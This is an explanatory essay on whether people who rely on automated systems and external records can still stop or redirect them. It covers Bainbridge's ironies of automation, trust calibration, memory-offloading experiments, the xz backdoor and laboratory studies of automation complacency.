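# Whether people who trust automated systems over their own memory can still stop or redirect them

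## What a person needs in order to stop or redirect an automated system

Automation is technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. A phone stores a patient's medication times, an autopilot keeps an aircraft on its heading, and a program writes code that a software developer then approves. People usually hand over such work because on most days the machine makes fewer mistakes than they would. The operator, or supervisor, is the person who stays responsible for the system while it runs, even if they no longer do any of the work. When the system fails, the operator has to intervene, perhaps after months or years in which nobody needed to.

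Redirecting an automated system means giving it a better course, which takes more knowledge than stopping it because the operator must also know what should be happening instead. A patient who suspects that the phone shows the wrong dose can ignore the reminder, but to take the right dose, the patient must either remember it or find it somewhere other than the phone. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for relying on a note or device to reduce what a person has to remember or work out. A paper prescription would allow an independent check, meaning a comparison of the system's output with evidence that does not come from the same system.

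### Trust, attention and awareness

Few operators understand a complex system completely, so they depend partly on trust. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it.

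Calibrated trust matches the system's actual reliability in each kind of situation. Over-trust exceeds that reliability, and distrust falls short of it. Both cause problems. As an example of distrust, Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who undermined the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them. Trust can also be right on average but wrong for particular tasks. If a translation program handles menus well and contracts badly, a user who trusts it moderately for both trusts it too little with menus and too much with contracts. Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which trust tracks particular functions or moments rather than the system as a whole.

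Lee and See list three kinds of information on which an operator could base such fine-grained trust: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Most operators have plenty of information about performance. But a long run of successes is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a new kind of situation, where the operator needs some idea of how it works.

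Automation complacency means checking a system less often than its risk warrants, so that failures go unnoticed or are noticed late. Someone who rarely checks a very reliable system whose failures do little harm is therefore not complacent. Automation bias means relying on the system's output, or on the absence of an alert, in place of other available evidence. For example, a writer might accept a spell-checker's wrong correction, or overlook a misspelling because the program did not underline it. The two overlap because a person who has stopped checking is also relying on the absence of an alert.

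People don't have to be lazy to stop watching an automated system closely. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for some time, this habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness, which laboratory experiments on complacency have examined since the 1990s.

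An operator who does look at the system still has to make sense of it. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits the standard account of how people do this to Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who set it out in 1995. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. A driver sees brake lights, understands that the car ahead is slowing, and anticipates that the gap will close. An operator can reach the first level without the others, for example by reading every dial correctly but not seeing that together they indicate a leak.

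People who take over a task from a machine tend to perform it more slowly and less well than people who were doing it all along. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. One cause is poor situation awareness, because watching is more passive than controlling and gives different feedback. Another is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

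The short paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why these problems arise together. It deals mainly with process plants, where operators control continuous physical processes from a control room, and takes further examples from aircraft. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect.

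In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. If the output starts to swing, that operator must also work out whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction.

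Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people don't use it often. They build up working knowledge of a process by trying things and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this. She also reported a concern that later operators would lack the experience of those monitoring automated plants in the early 1980s, who had once run them by hand.

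Besides this lasting knowledge, operators need to understand the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. An operator responding to an alarm at a failing plant does not have that time and must act on minimal information.

Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited research going back to 1950 in which even highly motivated people could watch effectively for only about half an hour when little was happening. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they are paying attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it. On one China Airlines flight, an engine lost power and the autopilot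 compensated by lowering a wing, so the crew did not notice the problem. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled and descended steeply.

An operator monitoring a computer that weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, cannot check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Yet the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for those decisions.

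When an operator has to take over manually, something is probably wrong with the process, and controlling it will take unusual actions. The operator should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to produce the opposite. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

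Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift or, where that is impossible, giving them practice on a simulator. Both are kinds of periodic review, which is any scheduled activity in which the operator examines the system or practises without it. Some reviews include an unaided test, which measures what a person knows or can do with the automated help switched off. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic that plants trained people to follow procedures and then relied on them to use their intelligence in situations the procedures didn't cover.

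She makes her argument without measuring how quickly skill decays or how much practice would preserve it, and some of the findings she reported complicate that argument. In one simulator study, pilots using autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation can therefore support understanding as well as erode it. In another study, a computer aid worsened overall performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

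Later writers have mostly built on Bainbridge's argument. In the tribute *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge by November 2016 and connected her ironies with accidents that happened after her paper. The accidents are stronger evidence for her argument than the citations, which show only its influence. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the idea to the profession's own remedies, including training and procedures, which may also enlarge the problem they are supposed to reduce. Their argument is a reason not to assume that periodic review works simply because it takes place.

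### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge explained how operators lose the ability to intervene. Sterz and colleagues asked what an overseer needs in order to be effective, assuming that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They give four conditions, all of which they consider necessary.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or the workplace ignores their objections by default. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control is the capacity to choose an action and carry it through. Lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles can be. Fitting intentions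 are the will to do the job properly. An overseer of university admissions who overrides the software to exclude applicants of a particular race has the other three but makes the outcome worse.

In this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation that leaves an overseer without power or knowledge therefore cannot coherently hold that person responsible when the system does harm. A legal duty to oversee, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, does not by itself create any of the four conditions.

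The scheme is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague so that they can be defined for each setting. Some evidence suggests that the conditions affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These are self-reports, not tests of what participants knew. Still, an overseer who feels unable to change anything has little reason to keep learning about the system.

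People can also lose motivation because the task is badly arranged. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Four workshops are a small basis for conclusions, but the time limit is enough to explain the frustration. An instruction to check everything can require more attention than a person can give in a working day.

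### Why stopping takes less knowledge than redirecting

How much an operator needs to know depends on what they have to do. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a factory robot who sees that it is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. That person needs to recognise the danger and know where the button is. They can work out why the robot moved as it did, and how it should have moved, after it stops. Someone correcting an unfair ranking of university applicants needs a view of what a fair ranking would be before they can replace it.

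Stopping an automated system is easier than redirecting it only where a halt is safe. Bainbridge thought a system should shut itself down if shutdown is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead, so its crew must redirect it whether or not they understand the fault. A person can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. Some failures, for example in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, develop within seconds and need a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.

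*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways that oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In what the paper calls synergy, the person overrides only the wrong outputs, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either would alone. Synergy depends on the person trusting the system only as much as it deserves in each case.

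A simple model shows how quickly these demands add up. Suppose software controls the chlorine dose at a waterworks and a faulty sensor leads it to add too little. The operator must notice that something is wrong, understand that the sensor is at fault, know what dose to set by hand, and set it before the water reaches customers. Assume that each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the one before it succeeded. Of 100 such failures the operator notices 90, understands 81, knows the right dose in about 73 and acts in time in about 66:

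0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561

The numbers are invented for illustration. Multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent, because each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous step.

If the operator can safely close the outlet and call an engineer, they only need to notice the problem and act in time. At 90% for each step, stopping succeeds 81% of the time, more often than redirecting, which requires the whole chain. A better alarm may help only a little. If the operator understands the problem only 50% of the time and the other steps stay at 90%, the whole chain succeeds about 36% of the time, and an alarm that made noticing certain would raise this to only about 41%. For the whole chain to succeed nine times in ten, each step would have to succeed about 97% of the time. In practice, an operator who is slow to find the fault also has less time to correct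 it.

Noticing a problem depends mostly on attention. Finding the fault and knowing the alternative depend on understanding, and acting in time depends on practised skill. An operator can keep one of these and lose another. For example, an engineer who designed the dosing system might explain it perfectly and still be slow at the controls. The following cases, from personal reminders to AI coding agents, test attention, understanding and practised skill to different degrees.

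## Personal records trusted over memory, and who chooses them

Diaries and to-do lists are among the simplest tools people use in place of memory. Self-help authors and software developers attach a rule to them, usually some version of "trust the system, not your memory". *Trust the System, Not Yourself* (Kim, 2026) gives a developer's reason for following it. Kim knew that a new feature needed an extra setting on the live servers, meant to add it later and forgot, and the feature failed. A month later Kim made nearly the same mistake with a different setting. Resolving to concentrate harder had not worked, so Kim recommends checklists, and scripts that block a software release while a setting is missing.

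The rule includes no way to notice that the system is wrong, and it relies on the person having already picked a good one.

### Getting Things Done and its weekly review

The best-known form of the rule is Getting Things Done (GTD), a method the productivity consultant David Allen described in his 2001 book of that name. Allen advises people to move every task, promise and stray idea out of their heads and into lists and files they trust. The method has five steps: collect, process, organise, review and do.

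The owner first collects anything that might matter, such as a letter, an email or a sudden idea, in an in-basket. The owner then goes through the items one at a time and decides whether each calls for action. If it doesn't, the owner throws it away, files it for reference or puts it on a "someday/maybe" list. If it does, the owner works out the next physical action and does it at once if it will take less than two minutes.

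Organising means putting everything else where the owner will see it at the right time. Appointments go on the calendar, jobs that need several actions go on a projects list, and jobs that somebody else is doing go on a "waiting for" list. The rest go on a list of next actions. The owner chooses from that list based on location, available time and energy, and only then priority.

Heylighen and Vidal (2008), in a paper also called *Getting Things Done*, follow one entry, "Plane tickets for Brussels", through the method. It begins in the plan for a trip and moves to "waiting for" once the traveller has ordered the tickets. If they don't arrive, the entry becomes a next action, to call the company. After the flight, the traveller puts the used tickets in the reference file as proof of expenses.

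Allen insists on trust because people stay anxious when they aren't sure they will remember everything. Someone who writes "renew passport" on a loose scrap of paper has to remember both the passport and the scrap. Kim observes that people whose notes are scattered stop trusting them and go back to relying on memory.

Heylighen and Vidal, who study cognition at the Free University of Brussels, add a psychological explanation. People recognise things much better than they recall them unprompted, and they can hold only about seven items in mind at once. With paper or a hard disk, they write, "what comes out is exactly what you put in".

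The review step keeps lists from going out of date and new letters and emails from piling up. Every day, the owner checks the calendar and then the next actions. In the weekly review, the owner empties all the inboxes, including the desk and the email account, updates each list and removes entries that no longer apply, such as a hotel booking for a cancelled trip.

Heylighen and Vidal regard regularly reviewing the list as a condition of genuine trust in the system. They write that most people do a similar review a few times a year, for example at New Year, and feel in control until unprocessed items accumulate and the plans no longer fit. An owner who has found several outdated entries has to double-check the rest, which takes the effort the list was supposed to save.

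The weekly review is a periodic review in the sense of the previous section, but it catches some faults much better than others. An owner who goes through their email will find a commitment that never reached the list. If the owner copied the wrong date from a letter and threw the letter away, rereading the list will not expose the mistake. The review is an independent check only when the owner compares the list with letters, emails or what other people say.

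There is very little direct evidence for the review. When Heylighen and Vidal searched in October 2007, they found 14 documents that cited Allen's book, none of which discussed the method in detail, and they knew of no empirical study of its claims. They thought the method would be hard to test. GTD sets no explicit priorities, so researchers have no obvious standard for measuring a gain in productivity, and they would learn little from a survey of satisfied users about why the method worked.

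Their argument for it is theoretical, and they admit that they had not reached the calm Allen promised while dealing with administrative hassles. The argument also doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly review. To do that, a researcher would have to give two groups the same lists, ask only one group to review them weekly, and count missed commitments and dead entries in both.

Psychologists have used word lists and trivia to test the narrower questions of what people remember after saving information and whether they notice when somebody has changed it.

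### What people lose and gain by saving

In "Google Effects on Memory" (*Science*, 2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported on people who typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to save the statements recalled fewer of them afterwards than those who expected it to erase them. The difference remained even when people were asked to remember the statements.

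The Sparrow paper has had a mixed replication record. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) describes a project in which five laboratories repeated 21 well-known experiments. Eight of the repeats found no significant evidence for the original result, and effects were on average about half as large as in the originals. FORRT's *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* lists the Sparrow paper among the 21, and psychologists generally count it among the eight failures. However, the project repeated a different experiment from the paper, on whether hard trivia questions bring computers to mind, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the result about saved files.

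Other work supports that result. Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remember saved information less well than deleted information, provided they think the saving process is reliable. In *Cognitive offloading increases false recall*, Lu, Kelly and Risko found a further drawback in three experiments. Participants wrote down lists of words related to one missing word, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" for "sleep". Those who expected to have their lists during the test were more likely to falsely recall the missing word. They seem to have remembered the gist of a list without the detail they needed to reject a plausible word that wasn't on it.

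Being able to save one set of material also helped people learn the next set, Stone and Storm found in three experiments reported in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*. When the work appeared in 2015, they called this the saving-enhanced memory effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, Storm explained it as offloading, in which people stop maintaining what they know they can look up and turn their attention to what is new. The British Psychological Society reported another explanation that the researchers considered, in which saving marks a boundary between the two sets and so keeps people from confusing them.

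Later studies also found this benefit. *Saving-enhanced performance* (2019) extended it from word lists to other demanding tasks done after saving. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, found it when participants saved only some of the items, which is closer to how people use a notebook.

In one of the 2015 experiments, the benefit disappeared for participants who had seen the saving process fail. This fits Allen's claim that people let go of a task only when they trust the record, although the experiment concerned word lists over a few minutes. The trust that produces the benefit also makes errors harder to notice, because a person who has stopped remembering a file's contents has less in memory to check the file against.

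### When somebody alters the record

In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) secretly added words to people's saved lists. In their first experiment, 72 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada each heard a list of about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a text file. The researcher then switched off the screen while the student counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, the student wrote the words on paper with the file open and rated, from 0 to 100%, how confident they were that each word had been on the original list.

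The researcher didn't tamper with the file in the first three rounds, which gave the students reason to trust it. During the counting in the fourth round, the researcher inserted a new word at the top or in the middle of the file. The students had heard the real list less than a minute earlier.

All 72 students wrote down the inserted word, but not all of them believed it, since 19 gave it a confidence of 0%. Those 19 may have thought their job was to copy the file. Average confidence was 79% for a word inserted in the middle and 46% for one at the top, compared with 89% for words the students had heard. When the researchers later said they might have added a word and asked which one, 53% picked correctly if it was at the top and 28% if it was in the middle. Guessing would have been correct about 5% of the time.

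A second experiment, with 40 people, added a surprise test after participants no longer had the file. They saw words one at a time and judged from memory whether each had been on the final list. They said yes to 60% of inserted words, 66% of genuine ones and 2.5% of completely new ones. Many participants had come to remember the false entry as genuine. Pilots in a simulator made a similar error, misremembering evidence after a false alarm.

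To address the copying problem, the third experiment had 120 participants judge each word separately with the file available, instead of writing out a list. They accepted the inserted word about 78% of the time and genuine words 98% of the time. Later, without the file, they accepted the inserted word nearly half the time. Those who had accepted it while the file was open were about twice as likely to accept it afterwards as those who had rejected it (54% versus 26%).

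Risko and colleagues think the experiments underestimate the danger, since people usually consult their records after days or months. But the experiments lacked some of the protection that ordinary records have, because a word inserted into a list of unrelated words doesn't look odd. An entry like "dentist, 3 a.m." would look odd in any diary. A wrong but plausible appointment would not, so it is more like the inserted word.

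In a follow-up, *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) tested what would make people more alert. In the first two experiments, they altered one list, told participants about it, and then altered the next list as well. The third experiment, with 160 people online, had no such disclosure. Before the final list, the researchers told half the participants that they would have to manage without their file, but then gave them the file anyway, with a word inserted.

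| Experiment and situation | Accepted the inserted word | Accepted a genuine word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (32 students): before the disclosure | 94% | 100% |
| 1: after the disclosure | 72% | 100% |
| 2 (80 people online): before the disclosure | 78% | 93% |
| 2: after the disclosure | 41% | 90% |
| 2 (80 others, told nothing): first altered list | 65% | 94% |
| 2: second altered list, still told nothing | 58% | 88% |
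| 3 (80 people): expected to have the file | 66% | 94% |
| 3 (80 others): expected not to have it | 44% | 91% |

In the second experiment, acceptance of the inserted word fell by 37 percentage points among people who had been told of the tampering and by 7 points among people who had not, so the disclosure accounts for roughly 30 points. Participants hardly lost confidence in genuine words, which suggests that they had become better at telling true entries from false ones, rather than more distrustful of the whole file. Even so, about two in five accepted a false word minutes after learning that the researchers had inserted one before.

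The drop in the third experiment, from 66% to 44%, probably happened because people who expected to lose the file tried harder to learn the words. Pereira and colleagues mention another possibility, that the file's unexpected return made people suspicious.

Given these results, an owner who rereads a list during the weekly review without checking it against anything may come to remember a false entry as true, and feel surer of it the following week. Heylighen and Vidal recommend doing the thinking before filing an item, so that reading the entry later triggers the action with no further reflection. This GTD practice saves effort when the entry is right, but it adds to the risk by removing the moment when the owner might have doubted the entry.

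Owners might review their list better if they first wrote down the commitments they remember for the coming week without looking, then opened the list and looked into every difference. Expecting this test might also make them learn their commitments better, as participants did when they expected to lose the file. Nobody has shown that this works with a real diary. It would also take away some of the relief that made the diary attractive, so it makes most sense for the few entries where a mistake would be serious, such as medication or a court date.

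### Choosing a system, relying on it and withdrawing trust

"Trust the system" is advice for someone who already has a system. People must still decide which systems deserve trust, and they must do so more than once. They choose a calendar program before they have used it, based on its features or a friend's recommendation. They continue to rely on it each time they read an entry and accept it. To stop trusting it, they need a reason to doubt it and another place to find their appointments.

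Risko and colleagues take a related distinction from the philosopher Santiago Arango-Muñoz. The selection problem is deciding whether to use one's own memory or an outside store, and the endorsement problem is deciding whether to accept what the store contains. The researchers told their participants to type everything, so the participants faced only the endorsement problem, and they failed at it. A person can therefore choose a sensible system and still go wrong when using it.

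In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook in which he writes everything he learns. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents should count among his beliefs. Their conditions are that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and accepts its contents automatically. They were less certain about requiring that he had also accepted each entry at some earlier time and written it down for that reason.

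"The Extended Mind" asks what belongs to a mind rather than what deserves trust, but its conditions also describe how an altered record does harm. Otto automatically accepts the entries in his notebook, including any that somebody else added and he never accepted before. Without a working memory, he cannot tell the two apart by reading. If a prankster changes the address, his good judgement in choosing a notebook does not help him, and he needs a street sign, a museum leaflet or a friend to correct it.

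Heylighen and Vidal rely on the same theory. They treat an external memory as part of the person because the person controls it completely, and their diagram shows it as sheltered from outside disturbances. A notebook in a locked drawer comes close to that, but a shared calendar doesn't because colleagues can change it. Yet they propose extending GTD to whole organisations through shared calendars, databases and task lists. Once several people can edit a record, its owner can no longer assume that it contains only the owner's own entries.

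The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped asking whether it will hold and can think about the rock. In *Trust and Operating Systems*, lecture notes for computing students at Stanford, Rosenblum adopts this view alongside more conventional definitions, for the practical reason that people who trusted nothing would have to do everything themselves and would worry constantly.

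If Nguyen is right, nobody can fully trust a system while constantly questioning it. But people can question it at set times, as the climber does by inspecting the rope before the climb. This may be the best defence of the weekly review, because questioning the lists on Friday lets the owner trust them for the rest of the week. The defence fails if the owner only tidies the lists and never asks whether the entries are true.

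In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can have good reason to believe something because an expert has good reasons for it, even if they could not follow those reasons themselves. Deferring can be more rational than working things out alone and badly. Scientists on large research teams also defer, relying on results they lack the training to check. On this view, requiring every operator to understand every system would lead to worse decisions.

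Under Hardwig's argument, a dependent person still has the smaller task of judging whom or what to depend on. Some people would like to delegate that judgment too, either to a body that certifies systems or to a machine that supervises them.

### Whether certification or a second machine can decide instead

Nobody can inspect everything they use. Rosenblum gives the example of Linux, an operating system whose core has more than eight million lines of code. Software developers trust it because other developers do, because it is popular on the code-sharing site GitHub, and because they respect its creator, Linus Torvalds. Rosenblum calls this trust by inference and considers it the strongest kind, but notes that some indicators are much weaker than others.

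An attack discovered in 2024 shows how weak reputation can be as a safeguard. The attacker wanted a way into ssh, the program administrators use to log in to distant computers. That program depended on the system's logging software, which depended on a small compression tool named xz. Someone calling himself Jia Tan spent years posing as a helpful volunteer on xz. Other accounts pressed the overworked lead maintainer to accept Tan's help, and Tan eventually received permission to change the code. He used it to add a backdoor that could have given access to Linux systems worldwide.

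Millions of people had reasonably left the choice to others, who had left it to someone else in turn. Eventually a single maintainer had to judge a stranger's character, and judged wrongly. Because people relied on reputation, almost nobody was looking at that decision. A person who grew curious about a slight slowdown in the login program discovered the altered version before it had spread widely.

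Formal certification can sometimes relieve users of deciding which system to trust. For example, a patient may measure their blood pressure at home with a monitor that an independent laboratory has tested on similar patients. The patient could not improve on the laboratory's judgement by studying the electronics. If a clinic selects the monitor, replaces it on schedule and recalls it when a fault is found, the patient does not have to choose. Someone must still decide which systems to trust, in this case people at the laboratory and the clinic, but not every operator has to.

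Even a good certificate covers only the conditions of the test. An excellent blood pressure monitor will give wrong readings if the patient's arm is too large for the cuff, and the laboratory won't know. A certificate from last year also can't show that the monitor fell this morning. Certification is therefore more useful for choosing a system than for deciding whether to keep relying on it, since the person using the system often has the only evidence about how it is working now.

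A second machine seems better suited to that job because it can monitor all day. Kim describes a script that runs a program's tests and blocks a change if they fail. When the outcome is this clear and stopping is harmless, the developer no longer needs to remember the tests, because the script both detects the failure and blocks the change. Someone still had to decide what to test, but they could do so once, in advance and without hurry.

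In general, though, a backup "moves the trust requirement to the backup system", as Rosenblum puts it. A trapeze artist with a safety net needs to trust their partner less and the net more. Kim draws a similar conclusion from experience. Automation can break unnoticed, so people need a second system to show whether it is still running. That second system can also break, like the alarms in Bainbridge's plants.

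A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows when this matters. Suppose a medication-reminder program fails on one day in 100, and a second program that checks it misses one failure in 100. If the two fail independently, a failure gets past both on one day in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that half of the first program's failures come from something the two share, such as the phone's clock, and that the second program misses all of those:

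0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.00505

That is about one day in 200. The second program has cut undetected failures by about half, though its owner may believe it has cut them to a hundredth. Neither program can show this, so somebody has to know that both read the same clock. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995, checks also used the same source as the system they were checking.

People can also tamper with automated monitors. Google's OSS-Fuzz service scans open-source software for faults, and Jia Tan sent it a change that disabled the check that would have exposed the backdoor in xz.

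Rosenblum reports that in April 2026, Linux's developers ruled that AI may help write code but only humans may contribute it, which leaves the final decision with people. Those contributors take full responsibility for every line. A ban had little appeal because the developers expected AI-assisted submissions to be hard to detect and thought some were useful. The rule settles who is responsible for mistakes, but not whether contributors understand the code they submit.

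### Records and systems that act by themselves

A paper diary and a reminder app may hold the same appointments, but they fail in different ways. A record contains what its owner, or someone else with access, put in, and it stays as it is until a person reads it. An automated system selects which message to show, moves a meeting or withholds an alert as unnecessary, all without being prompted.

Kim arranges ways to prevent a known mistake on a ladder, from least to most effective: memory, notes, checklists, automatic reminders, checks that block progress, and full automation. Kim advises using methods higher on the ladder for frequent or catastrophic mistakes and a note for trivial ones. Someone who wanted to discover new mistakes would rank the methods differently.

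With less automated records, such as a diary, the person starts the process, and someone who hasn't looked today knows that they haven't. With automatic reminders and more automated systems, the machine starts it, and the lack of a reminder can mean either that nothing is due or that the reminder has failed.

Rosenblum gives the example of a person with diabetes who wears a sensor that sends blood-sugar readings to a phone over Bluetooth. The phone sounds an alert when the level changes, so the person no longer has to keep testing drops of blood. In one case the phone's operating system dropped the Bluetooth connection without notice, and the alerts stopped. The wearer had chosen a sensible device, and the fault lay in the phone. To a wearer waiting for alerts, the lost connection would have seemed the same as a steady blood-sugar level.

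To check the true level without the phone, the wearer needs test strips and the ability to use them. Someone who stopped using strips years ago may have neither.

A person can review a diary by comparing its entries with letters and crossing out those that no longer apply. To review a glucose alarm, the wearer has to check that it would still sound, by testing the connection and occasionally comparing a reading with a finger-prick blood test. Reading through past alerts is not enough, because they don't include the alerts that failed to sound.

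Diary owners also have the advantage of having written the entries themselves, so a false one may seem unfamiliar. The experiments show that this advantage is smaller than most people would expect. People who wear a sensor have no memory to compare with its readings, so they can judge a reading only by how they feel, by another measurement or by knowing how the sensor tends to go wrong.

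## Laboratory operators who monitor a reliable automated system

People who wear a glucose sensor rarely find out how many alerts it failed to give. In a laboratory, experimenters introduce the failures deliberately, so they can count how many people notice. Much of what psychologists know about automation complacency comes from such experiments.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) set the pattern for later work. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

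The researchers varied the routine's reliability, or the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose routine kept changing. A likely reason is that operators who see steady performance have no cause to revise their first impression.

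*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of research papers for the US Navy, reports detection rates from the same laboratory. Participants who were not pilots detected over 75% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges themselves. When they backed up the routine, they detected only about 32% of the malfunctions it missed. Among eight experienced pilots, the rate fell less, from about 70% by hand to about 55% with the routine in charge.

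These rates do not mean that people would have been safer without the routine. Suppose that it detects 90 of every 100 malfunctions and the operator catches 32% of the other ten. Together they catch about 93, compared with 75 for a person working by hand. An operator who stayed as attentive as a person working by hand would raise the total to between 97 and 98, so inattention lets about four more malfunctions through. If the routine detects only half of them, operator and routine together catch 66, and the person would do better alone. On these figures the routine stops being worth having when its reliability falls below about 63%:

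0.63 + 0.37 × 0.32 ≈ 0.75

The calculation assumes that the operator catches the same share of failures however reliable the system is, but in practice people adjust somewhat. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

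### Where the attention goes

When Parasuraman and colleagues asked people only to monitor the engines, the participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. So they could recognise a malfunction, and two hours of work had not left them too tired to see one. They missed malfunctions when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

Raja Parasuraman and the German psychologist Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for limited attention. An operator who neglects the steering sees the aircraft drift off course at once, but neglecting the gauges usually has no visible effect because the automated routine deals with most malfunctions. Attention therefore moves to the manual work.

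Learned carelessness can then reinforce itself, because inattentive operators miss failures that might have made them more careful. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They thought automation bias depends on similar processes, since a person who accepts a wrong recommendation has often paid too little attention to the evidence against it.

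Eye-tracking studies support this account. According to Merritt and colleagues, operators who missed failures had looked at the automated part of the screen less than operators who caught them. But complacency persisted when two other teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid looking at it. Looking is not enough, because a person can have a gauge in view while thinking about the steering.

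Complacency also seems to differ from trust in machines. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would check automated systems in imagined situations where they were busy. People who thought monitoring was important said they would check more often (a correlation of −0.42 between that attitude and complacency). The relationship held after the researchers controlled for general trust in machines. In real situations, people may check less than they say they would.

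In a more recent experiment, participants did little except monitor. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the effect of waiting a long time for an event from the effect of having worked for a long time. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. Its values for altitude, speed, heading and flaps constantly varied slightly. Occasionally the autopilot made a larger change to one of them, lasting three seconds, and participants had to press a key to say whether it went in the same direction as the previous large change. A change in the same direction counted as correct, and one in the opposite direction counted as a mistake by the autopilot.

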